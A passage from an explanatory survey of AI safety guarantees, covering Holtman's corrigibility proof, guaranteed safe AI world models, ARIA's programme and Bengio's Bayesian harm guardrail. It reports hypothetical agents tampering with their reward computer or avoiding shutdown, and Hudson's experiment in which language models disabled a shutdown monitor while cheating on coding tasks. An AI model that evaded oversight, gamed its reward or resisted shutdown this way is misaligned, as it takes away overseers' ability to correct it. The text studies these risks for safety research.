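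A reader of Holtman's post announcing the work, *New paper*, raised a similar worry about the learning agent. If it predicts that the terminal does nothing, it may also predict that puzzled people will try to repair it, and so avoid situations in which they use the terminal. Holtman replied that this was the incentive in the second factory, and that agents with nothing left to learn also have this incentive.

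S1 also causes what Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In another simulation, just before the upload, the agent stopped production to build extra petrol machinery, which it never used. He compares the agent to a government agency that keeps paying a subsidy until the day the policy changes, and considers the blindness useful because it keeps the people above the agent in control.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, class the layer as a "utility indifference" method. They write that such methods do not encourage the agent to maintain equipment that it uses only for shutting down, make sure that people give it the right instructions, or avoid building other agents that resist correction. Holtman acknowledges similar gaps, including that an agent may take the terminal apart for spare parts.

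Carey and Everitt's own criterion is stronger and requires that the agent do the user no harm on average. To meet it, an agent must obey requests to shut down, be safe to shut down, and ensure that the user asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse. Whether the last requirement holds depends on the particular user and situation, so nobody could prove it for every environment.

### The bridge designer's factor of 3

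Holtman compares designing such an agent to designing a bridge. The bridge designer runs a computer model many times with different assumptions about extreme weather, earthquakes and traffic. In every run, the force on each piece of steel must stay below the steel's strength divided by a safety factor, such as 3. For a beam that would fail at 900 kilonewtons, the limit is 300.

The factor has to cover several kinds of uncertainty. The strength of steel varies, but manufacturers have good figures for how much. Records of past storms and traffic also help, but they leave doubt about future extremes. Feedback is the hardest to deal with. Wind can make a bridge deck swing, and the traffic on it may react in ways that make the swinging worse. Neither equations nor simulations can estimate this risk reliably, so part of the factor is a margin for risks that nobody knows how to calculate.

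Holtman describes the proof as having a "seemingly large advantage" for the AI designer, but explains why this advantage is incomplete. If the learning agent's properties hold in every environment, they hold in the one where the factory will stand, so the designer would seem not to need to estimate the storms there.

### The computer outside the world

In Holtman's model, events change the state of the world, but the agent's computer and software are not part of that state. He calls the computer a "Platonic" entity, a mathematical object that nothing can damage. The model can include a power cut that stops every machine in the factory, but not one that stops the agent.

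Real computers can fail without being attacked. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, lists intermittent power, heat, worn components and random hardware faults among the causes. These faults can spread into perception, planning and control. If one changes how the agent chooses its actions, S1 and S2 may no longer hold for that agent. Attackers are a further danger, and Holtman's earlier *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) left open how well a similar layer would hold up in "hostile universes".

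Holtman recommends backup power supplies that last long enough for a safe shutdown during a power cut. Damage is harder to prevent because the agent may have a motive to cause it. It could raise its reward by feeding false production figures into its own computer. His example design therefore puts the computer in a separate building, with sensors watching 5 metres of mostly empty space around it. Anything that enters this zone triggers an alarm and a penalty in the agent's reward. He also caps the reward for building cars and makes the penalty just large enough to cancel whatever the agent could gain by cheating. If the penalty were huge, a capable agent would stop building cars and devote all its resources to guarding the computer, which might endanger bystanders.

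The 5 metres play the same role as the bridge designer's 3. Someone has to choose the distance, the sensors and the size of the penalty, and a good choice depends on what is likely to approach the computer. The penalty also deters the agent only if the agent predicts it.

Holtman describes two ways prediction could fail. In one, the agent paints pink polka dots on a robot and sends it to tamper with the computer. The agent has no record of a spotted robot entering the building, and wrongly predicts that the sensors will almost certainly miss it. In the other, the agent modifies the factory's equipment to speed up production without foreseeing that the change will cause an explosion.

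The spotted robot violates the proof's premise that nothing can damage the computer, but the explosion is consistent with every premise, and S1 and S2 can remain true until the factory blows up. Holtman expects the risk of such an explosion to be harder to estimate. Engineers can simulate large objects entering a building fairly well, but a modified factory may have feedback loops like those of a swinging bridge, and an agent that works with people would have worse ones. In both cases, safety depends on how well a learned model predicts situations missing from its training data, which the proof doesn't cover.

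### Who decides that 5 metres is enough

Holtman answers that engineering communities already make such decisions through what he calls safety cultures. These are written and unwritten rules, reached by consensus, for deciding what to do when science and statistics give no definite answer. They specify which simulations and tests to run, and where an expert's gut feeling is acceptable. They also contain value judgements. Car engineers accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft engineers do, and some communities care more about legal liability than about safety. The rules change as tools improve, or after disasters. Holtman expects each industry to extend its own rules to AGI. He doesn't say what the rules should be, because he thinks an academic paper should not propose a specific solution where the scientific method does not yield a clean one.

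This is a convincing account of how engineers work, and no theorem could fully replace their judgment, since how much risk to accept is partly a question of values. But it mostly leaves the problem for others to solve. Bridge engineers can trust a factor of 3 because they have built many bridges and could study the ones that collapsed. The builders of the first factory run by an AGI would have no such record. Holtman himself warns that people may not survive the discovery of a loophole in the agent's goals, in which case nobody would be left to revise the rules. Experience can also mislead when conditions change, as when Waymo's confirmation checks worked in smaller power cuts but failed in a large one. A committee that approves 5 metres is still making a distributional assumption, even if all its members agree.

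The proof does make the committee's work easier. As long as the computer works as designed, the committee doesn't need to estimate who will change the agent's goals or how often, because the agent's choices don't depend on either. Holtman also knows the kind of people he is leaving the problem to. In *New paper* he mentions having worked in several industrial safety cultures, and he now takes part in AI standardisation, where people write rules of this kind.

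### Agents inside the world they model

A better proof might include the computer in the world, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019) had already explained in *Embedded Agency* why this is difficult. They compare Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. The true world may then be missing from the possibilities she considers, in which case many of the usual guarantees no longer hold. Holtman calls their research agenda "highly speculative" because it depends on breakthroughs in old puzzles about self-reference, and he prefers established engineering methods. His choice is reasonable for practical engineering, but it leaves the computer outside the proof.

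Theorists have made some progress since. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) altered AIXI, an idealised agent that treats itself as outside its world, so that it predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, the altered agent can fail to learn even a world in which each observation repeats the last action. They don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause this failure. A corrected version does learn worlds without randomness.

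*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict both the world and themselves. Their predictions converge on the truth even if the data are not i.i.d. and the future differs from the past. This requires an assumption about support, called a "grain of truth", that the true universe, including the agent, is among the hypotheses the agent starts with. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, a mathematical device, to construct agents that satisfy this assumption while considering every computable universe, but according to Demski and Garrabrant, agents based on these oracles need unlimited processing power.

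Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that Holtman's method for correcting an agent's goals doesn't work when the world includes the agent. Hudson makes the goal part of the world, so that events can change it, and lets the agent refuse updates without penalty. The agent then receives the reward it would have got by refusing, plus a small bonus if it accepts, so it gains nothing by blocking updates in a way that carries a penalty. To show that this doesn't hurt performance, Hudson assumes that an action has the same effects on the rest of the world whatever the agent's goal is, which is much like C2. Hudson expects this assumption to fail in practice, since people will probably cooperate more with an agent that accepts correction.

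Unlike Holtman, Hudson also tested the idea on language models. Three models received coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, along with a warning that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told that they could, but 1% of the time when told to pursue the transformed goal instead. This is evidence that the idea can change the behaviour of existing systems, at least through instructions. But Hudson makes only the goal part of the modelled world. In the model, the machinery that turns the goal into actions still never breaks. Hudson also warns that an agent that accepts every update can do serious damage before anyone sends one.

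*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets a more modest requirement, that an agent respect shutdown requests only in stated circumstances. It does not address whether the agent should repair or preserve its own safety equipment. Engineers who adopted this version would have to list the circumstances, much as the bridge designer lists storms, earthquakes and traffic.

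## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs relative to a stated world model

Engineers who use Holtman's proof must judge, outside the mathematics, what might damage the agent's computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches in which developers write such judgements down as a world model and prove the system safe relative to it. Such a proof still depends on assumptions about the world, but a regulator or a rival engineer can read and dispute them.

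### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification within the world model and produces evidence that outsiders can audit.

For the office robot, the specification might be that it never touches a person while moving. The world model would specify the range of floor friction, the reach of the sensors and the speeds at which people walk. The verifier would look for a proof that the robot stops in time in every situation the model allows. Without a world model, it could prove only facts about the program's inputs and outputs. It could prove, for example, that the robot brakes whenever a sensor reports an object within a metre, but not that the robot stops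 in time, because that also depends on the floor's friction.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept guarantees weaker than a proof that harm is impossible. The verifier may prove an upper limit on the probability of harm, or produce an estimate that approaches such a limit as the computation runs longer. They still ask that the world model cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

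Proponents of guaranteed safe AI think tests alone cannot assure that powerful systems are safe. For example, a million miles without an accident may not predict how safe a driverless car will be if human drivers later become more aggressive around driverless cars.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if developers managed to build it. Two levels of the ranking include a probabilistic causal model, which specifies what causes what, and with what probability.

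| Level | World model | Where the assumptions are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | In the simulator's learned parameters |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | In models that testers compare with human-made ones |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models | In models that human experts have fully audited |
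| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | In the laws of physics and the starting conditions |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | In the definition of a possible world |

The video generator that DeepMind used to test robots is at level 1. A developer at level 2 would check, for instance, whether the learned generator assigns enough probability to models from the scientific literature. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, but an economy or an ecosystem is too complicated to model this way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of such a model as readable programs, which experts would then audit.

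Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At level 0, the developers have not identified their assumptions. At level 5, the specification has to hold whatever the world is like, and few useful specifications can. For example, no proof over all possible worlds can show that the robot never touches anyone, because in some of those worlds its brakes never work. A proof at this level has to concern something narrower. Holtman's proof, for example, concerns how an agent chooses its actions.

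At Level 4, designers would also have to infer some facts from data. A perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on what human cells contain. Designers would also have to prove that the system never enters conditions where the physical theories might be inaccurate.

A single system can combine levels. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of modelling sensors at level 5 and social phenomena much less rigorously.

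### People as sets of possible behaviours

People are the hardest part of most world models. An accurate model of a person would be about as complex as an AGI and probably unreadable, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose using nondeterminism here too. The verifier would check a set of possible behaviours for each person, just as it checks a range of floor friction.

On the most slippery floor in its model, the office robot takes 0.51 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second, and travels 0.26 metres. Suppose the model allows people to walk towards it in any pattern at up to 1.5 metres per second. In 0.51 seconds a person can cover 0.77 metres, so the robot has to start braking when they are 1.03 metres apart. The engineers don't need to know why people move as they do. But if they want to cover someone running at 5 metres per second, the distance rises to 2.8 metres, and the robot will spend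 much of its day standing still in a busy corridor.

The behaviours in the set can themselves be probabilistic. Suppose the robot passes 20 doorways on each trip, and the model limits the chance that someone steps out of any particular doorway to 1 in 1,000. The chance that anyone steps out during a trip is then at most 2%, whether or not the events are independent. But independence matters if the robot can avoid one person and not two. If the doorways are independent, two or more people step out on at most about 1 trip in 5,300. If the model leaves the dependence open, the verifier has to allow for people always coming out in pairs, for instance at the end of a meeting, and the limit rises to 1 trip in 100. An engineer who had allowed for this kind of dependence when planning for the robotaxi blackout would have needed far more staff or a different protocol.

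### One error in 10,000 steps

A model can be wrong even after experts have audited it. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With an ε of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, this is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A robot that takes ten steps a second completes them in 17 minutes. Keeping the assurance at 99% for those 17 minutes requires an ε of about 1 in a million, which gives only 75% over an eight-hour day.

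The 37% is a lower bound, and the real figure may be much higher, because many errors do no harm. For example, a model that misjudges the colour of the carpet is wrong at every step without endangering anyone. If the engineers can count only the errors that affect whether the specification is met, they can use a smaller ε.

The formula also makes an assumption about dependence between steps. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors, is at most ε. If ε is only the overall share of steps with errors, the errors could be spread so that almost every run of 10,000 steps contains exactly one, and the guarantee would be close to zero. If errors instead come in bursts of 100 steps, with the same overall rate of 1 in 10,000, a burst starts about once in a million steps and 99% of runs contain no errors. Clustering was the danger for the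 robotaxis, but it helps here because a single error is enough to void the proof.

### When the planner searches the model

Engineers would usually estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with what happens in ordinary operation. But a capable AI system searches the model for a plan that scores well, and that plan may fall outside ordinary operation.

Suppose a planner searches for the fastest route through a large warehouse, using a world model that is right about 9,999 routes in 10,000. On the remaining one, the model omits a glass partition, so the route looks faster than any correctly modeled route. A route picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running into glass. But a planner that compares 100,000 routes will find about ten with missing partitions and choose one of them because they look fastest, which raises the chance of an error to almost 1. The verifier will approve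 the route because the partition isn't in the model.

So the formula holds for a plan found by search only if ε limits the error for every state and action that a plan could reach. An average over past operation is not enough. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem with specifications, where a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure (Goodhart's law). They require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that there is no incentive to keep raising its safety score. This does not remove the pressure from other objectives, such as the warehouse planner's search for speed.

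Developers could also restrict the planner's choice. If it may pick only from 1,000 routes that people drew up without reference to the model's errors, the chance that any of them crosses a missing partition is at most 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 10%. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, proposes a stricter limit to stop an AI from hiding messages or side effects in its answers. The verifier could require a proof that the proposed solution is the only one, so the AI could only give that answer or decline. Most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, so developers would have to add requirements until only one was left.

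Monitoring is the other main defence. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching during use for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and handing control to a trustworthy backup if they appear, because switching a system off can be dangerous, as with a moving car. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety over the next couple of steps. Cao and Bansal's filter does something similar with a learned model.

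Verifying only a short period at a time makes each proof easier but does not reduce the total risk. With an ε of 1 in 10,000 per step, a proof over 100 steps gives 99% assurance, and 100 such proofs in a row give 37%, the same as one proof over all 10,000 steps. The total risk falls only if the monitor notices an error before it causes harm, or if new observations correct the model between proofs. If the camera cannot see glass, neither will happen for errors about glass.

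### Is "i.i.d." a world model?

Vinayak Pathak asked what use the framework's guarantee is if nobody knows what happens when the real world departs from the model. He would have preferred a guarantee like those in learning theory, which hold for any fixed distribution. But he wondered whether he had misunderstood the term "world model", and whether it might mean the precise assumptions behind a proof.

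Joar Skalse, one of the framework's two lead authors, replied that the i.i.d. assumption could count as a very simple world model, but he had much more detailed ones in mind. Useful safety specifications, he argued, need a model of the physics around the system, and perhaps of human behaviour. He expected such models to be hard to build, but no harder than the problems in other alignment research. He pointed out that cryptography and aircraft control provide useful guarantees without a wholly accurate model.

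Skalse is right that "the distribution stays the same" is a claim about the world that can be false, but the two kinds of model still support different conclusions. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the office robot's engineers can bound its average collision rate without knowing anything about friction. If they instead assume a range of friction, they can show that the robot stops in time on every floor within that range, without knowing how often floors are wet. The detailed model is easier to check in advance because someone can measure friction in the building, whereas nobody can measure in July whether the distribution will be the same in January. But the detailed model contains many more claims, and a single false one can invalidate the proof.

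### Dickson's criticism and Ammann's reply

In a long critique of the approach, Andrew Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has precise symbolic models of the physical world. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the computer's design was free of certain bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail during the descent.

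Dickson thinks the gap is widest for the threats that matter most. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of a virus's activity inside a human body, starting from detailed measurements of that body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He also asks how anyone could confirm that a physical machine is the one the proof describes. He thinks AI may help find proofs, but he sees much less evidence that it will soon help build the models.

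Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that every guarantee concerns a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees may be entirely right without specifying the true value. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. The friction range is a sound overapproximation as long as every real floor's friction falls within it.

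Ammann applies this to Dickson's virus. She argues that to guarantee a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could let the virus in. This does not require simulating a body; each calculation covers a patch of membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it cannot distinguish a helpful virus from a harmful one.

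This is a much smaller calculation than Dickson's, and it shows how a cautious model can leave out detail that would be impossible to model. But it is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete and pairs of proteins account for every way a virus can enter a cell. The model would not cover a virus that needed two of its proteins to act together. The guarantee also covers only infection, so a screening company would need further models for toxins.

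Dickson and Ammann disagree less about certainty than he suggests. He says supporters hope to prove failure rates of 0%, while Ammann lists weaker guarantees, such as a proof that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. She also considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thinks it is a better fit for electricity grids and supply chains.

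People still disagree about whether engineers can build models that are cautious enough to be sound and narrow enough to be useful. One critic, commenting under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the claim that they can "risible" and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The remark about monitoring seems unfair, because a conditional guarantee gives engineers a good reason to monitor its conditions. The first objection is harder to answer. Ammann's own example of a successful abstraction is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulator that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The robot beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the simulator's error.

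Another reason for optimism, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, is that an AI system that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. This shows that some adequate model could exist, but it might exist only as billions of numbers inside the AI, where no one can audit it. The AI's task is also easier, because it only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

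### ARIA's move to cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on the approach through a £59 million programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began under David "davidad" Dalrymple, the framework's first author. Ammann now directs it, and Dalrymple is an adviser.

The plan has changed considerably. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme originally aimed to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely.

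ARIA had also planned to pay for specialised AI that could use the programme's modelling tools. It cancelled that part in late 2025 and moved £18 million to the tools themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in late 2027.

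ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and it still hopes to reach energy grids and clinical trials. The change also moves the programme to a field where world models are relatively small. When an AI translates a program into another language, for example, Dalrymple and colleagues need the model to cover only the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Earlier work suggests this can succeed. According to Ammann, formally verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. But attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the models had left out.

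Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. This supports part of Dickson's case. Faster theorem proving removes one obstacle, but it does not show whether the world model is right.

### A limit on harm when the right theory is unknown

Engineers who cannot settle on one world model can use many. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that uses a set of theories about the world to estimate an action's risk of harm, and blocks the action if that estimate is too high. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the theory assigned to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1, giving the posterior probabilities.

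Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The true risk therefore cannot be higher than the most pessimistic member's estimate. In practice, some members are much less credible than others, so the guardrail has to combine caution with plausibility.

Suppose the office robot is about to enter a corridor and has three theories about the floor, each with a prior of one third:

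| Theory | Posterior after some data | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dry tile | 90% | 0.1% |
| Fresh wax | 9% | 5% |
| Oil | 1% | 50% |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 1%, which might be acceptable. If the floor is oily, that estimate is far too low.

The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its chance of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's chance of harm as its risk estimate. Here the products are 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.005, so it picks oil and puts the risk at 50%. Bengio and colleagues first prove that, once there is enough i.i.d. data, this estimate never falls below the true risk. This holds because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it. If the guardrail then picks a different theory, that theory has a lower posterior but at least as large a product, so its chance of harm must be at least as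 high as the true theory's. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The second result drops the i.i.d. assumption. Each theory is a probability distribution over the whole sequence of observations, so it can include drift, seasons and the effects of the robot's own actions. The true theory may never have the highest posterior, but Bengio and colleagues show that, for any δ, its posterior stays above δ times its prior forever with probability at least 1 − δ. They compare the inverse of the posterior to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, a buyer who waited for that rise could expect to make money.

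The guardrail therefore ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true theory.

In the corridor example, if the engineers set α to 0.05, they keep the dry tile and wax theories. The estimated risk is 5%, and the guarantee holds with a probability of about 85%. If they set α to 0.005, they also keep the oil theory, which raises the estimated risk to 50% and the probability that the guarantee holds to 98.5%. They can calculate the guarantee's probability only because all three theories have the same prior. In general, they need the prior of the true theory, and they don't know which theory is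 true.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried these guardrails in a small simulated game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent picks one of ten options and receives a reward, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 possible theories about how the rewards work, all with the same prior, and one is true by construction. A 95% guarantee therefore requires an α below about 1 in 20,000.

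In 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail with a very small α prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With a large α, it rarely rejected actions, and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for i.i.d. data was also very cautious, although the data in this game were not i.i.d.

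The guardrail's estimate met or exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem requires. But with a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Less dangerous actions raised the overall rate, just as highway trips raised the vans' overall coverage to 90%.

### The true theory has to be in the prior

Both results require the true theory to have a prior above zero. The game guaranteed this, but nobody can guarantee it for an office building. The second result allows any kind of distribution shift, as long as some theory on the list already describes how the world will shift. So the prior limits these results as the support limits other methods, except that it covers possible worlds rather than possible events.

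Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing from the list and the data are i.i.d., the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth. Closeness here is measured by relative entropy, the average rate at which data count against a theory. The closest theory may still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose a robot starts a fire on 1 trip in 10,000, and the list holds only two theories, with equal priors. The optimistic theory puts the rate at 1 in a million, and the pessimistic one puts it at 1 in 100. Both are wrong by a factor of 100, but the relative entropy is about 0.0004 for the optimistic theory and 0.0095 for the pessimistic one, because each trip without a fire counts more against the theory that predicts more fires. After 2,000 trips, the evidence will nearly always favour the optimistic theory so strongly that even the cautious rule selects it, and the guardrail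 will underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

An online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that this condition undermines the whole result. To confirm that the list contains an adequate theory, someone would have to check that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the guarantee was meant to solve. The criticism is largely right, but the theorem makes the problem smaller, because engineers who cannot tell whether a floor is dry, waxed or oily may still be able to list all three possibilities. The theorem does not help with a hazard that nobody thought to list.

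They could try to include every theory that a computer program can express. A standard proposal does this and halves the prior for each extra bit of program length. If the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior is about 1 in 10³⁰, and α has to be smaller still. Another theory might agree with the true one about everything so far but predict disaster if the robot takes its next step. It might need another 50 bits, which would make it about 10¹⁵ times less probable than the true theory. That is still far too probable for the guardrail to ignore, and no past data can count against it, so the robot would never move. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution among their open problems.

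Another problem is that the system's data may not show what counts as harm. Suppose a camera reports whether the robot has broken a vase. Harm could be the broken vase itself or the report of a broken vase. Both theories fit all the data while the camera works, so the data cannot show which is right. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both. If covering the camera counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to cover it.

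A practical guardrail would also have to approximate the posteriors with a neural network, because calculating them exactly takes too long. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to find loopholes in that approximation. This is the same problem as the warehouse planner's, but with errors in the risk estimate instead of missing glass.

### A predictor that is safe relative to its own evidence

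*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) addresses the risk that the network itself might distort its estimates. A predictor that had acquired its own goals could report low risks for actions that served them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose training a network to approximate the posterior without having any stake in the results.

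The training is meant to achieve this in two ways. First, the data distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x is true", so the network explains people's goals and opinions without adopting them. Second, the training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. A guardrail then withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They assume that very few possible predictors do this, and support the assumption with arguments about how many separate errors a harmful plan would need. They also argue that nothing in the training favours those few predictors.

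This guarantee is relative to the posterior, the best forecast that the prior and the data support, not to the true distribution of events. It does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data. Bengio and colleagues explain that this turns the usual worry about moving from training to deployment into a question of how closely optimisation makes the network match the posterior. The earlier harm bound applied to the true risk, so it required the prior to include the true theory. The new result does not need that condition because it guarantees nothing about the true risk.

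Suppose the records contain nothing about oil on office floors, so the posterior puts the risk of a trip at 1 in a million. An honest predictor will report that figure, and the guardrail will let the robot proceed. The theorem still holds even if there is oil in the corridor and the robot hits someone.

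## How to check a claim that a method is distribution-free

A theorem about a robot can hold while the robot hits someone, so a buyer needs to know exactly what a safety claim guarantees. Suppose a company sells a warehouse robot that carries shelves along aisles where people also walk, and its brochure calls the robot "distribution-free 99.9% safe". A buyer can work out what this means by asking six questions:

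1. Which assumption does the method do without: support, shape, independence or stability?
2. Does the promised probability average over calibration samples, cases or time steps?
3. Which bounds and sets did the engineers fix in advance?
4. Does the system change its own data?
5. Would a useless method also satisfy the guarantee?
6. Does the guaranteed quantity bear on the harm at issue?

The order is deliberate. Until the buyer knows which assumptions remain and what the probability refers to, there is no definite guarantee to examine.

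### What the 99.9% refers to

The buyer first asks how the company arrived at its figure. A model in the robot predicts where each nearby person will be one second later. In March the company recorded 999 encounters between robots and people in its own test warehouse, picked one moment at random from each, and measured how far the person was from the predicted position. The largest error was 0.8 metres, so the robot now stays at least that far from every predicted position. This is split conformal prediction with a target of 99.9%. The threshold is the 999th smallest error, because 0.999 × (999 + 1) = 999, and with 999 errors that is the largest one.

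The method therefore makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. It still assumes that the buyer's encounters are exchangeable with those in the test warehouse, which restricts both how cases depend on one another and how conditions may change. For example, the guarantee doesn't apply if the buyer's staff ride scooters and nobody in the test warehouse did.

The brochure's wording could also describe other methods. A rule that enlarges the circle after each miss doesn't assume independence or stability, but it controls only the long-run average miss rate. A proof that covers every walking speed up to 2 metres per second needs no probabilities, but it doesn't cover anyone faster. Scooters would break the conformal guarantee and fall outside the proof, but the long-run guarantee would still hold, so the buyer needs to know which method the company used to judge how much scooters matter.

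The 99.9% is an average over calibration samples, but the company has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for i.i.d. cases without ties, the coverage from a single sample follows a Beta distribution. Coverage falls below 99.9% if none of the 999 recorded errors was among the largest 0.1% of all possible errors, which has a probability of 0.999^999, or about 37%. In about one in seven samples, the true miss rate is more than twice the advertised 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident of at least 99.9% coverage, the company would have to use the largest of about 3,000 errors, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

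The coverage figure is also an average over encounters, so coverage may be much lower when someone steps out from behind a shelf. No useful distribution-free method can guarantee the same coverage for every exact situation.

The company measured one moment per encounter, so its 99.9% figure doesn't determine how many encounters contain a miss. Suppose an encounter lasts five seconds and the robot makes ten predictions a second, or 50 per encounter. If misses fill whole encounters, 1 encounter in 1,000 contains a miss. If no encounter contains more than one miss, 50 in 1,000 do. With 2,000 encounters a day, between 2 and 100 would contain a miss. The company could remove this ambiguity by scoring each encounter by its largest error. The guarantee would then apply to whole encounters, though the circle would have to be bigger.

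### Choices made before and after seeing the data

Suppose the engineers actually recorded 1,003 encounters and, after seeing the errors, discarded the four largest as sensor faults. The threshold is then the fifth-largest of the original errors. A new error is equally likely to take any of 1,004 ranks, and five of those are above the threshold, so the miss rate averages about 0.5%, five times the advertised rate. The faults may have been genuine, but the buyer's robots will have them too. The guarantee would have held for the remaining encounters if the engineers had written a rule for sensor faults in advance and made the robot stop whenever the rule applied.

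Methods that work for any sequence of events also need a limit fixed in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a general bound for rules like the office robot's stopping clearance. The step size η is the increase after a miss plus the decrease after a success, which was 20 millimetres for that robot. If no error can exceed B and the radius starts between 0 and B, the miss rate after T predictions is within

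(B + η) / (ηT)

of the target. With a target of 0.1%, a step size of 0.1 metres and a maximum error of 3 metres, the miss rate is at most 0.2% after 31,000 predictions, which takes 52 minutes at ten predictions a second. If a tracking fault can put a person 30 metres from the true position, the same assurance takes more than eight hours. If nobody can name a maximum, the errors can keep outgrowing the radius and the formula guarantees nothing.

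### How the robot's caution changes people's behaviour

The company recorded its encounters before it added the circles. A robot with circles brakes earlier, and workers who learn that it always gives way may start to cut in front of it. Suppose 5% of the recorded encounters were close crossings, and the circles miss 2% of these and none of the others. The overall miss rate is then 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. If close crossings rise to 30% of encounters, the miss rate rises to 0.6%, even though the prediction model is as good as before.

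The company could record new encounters with the circles switched on, but a new radius might change people's behaviour again, as with Cao and Bansal's filter. By checking a random sample of real encounters, as with the chatbot answers described earlier, it could at least measure the current miss rate without assuming that workers still behave as they did in March.

### Guarantees that are too weak or too good

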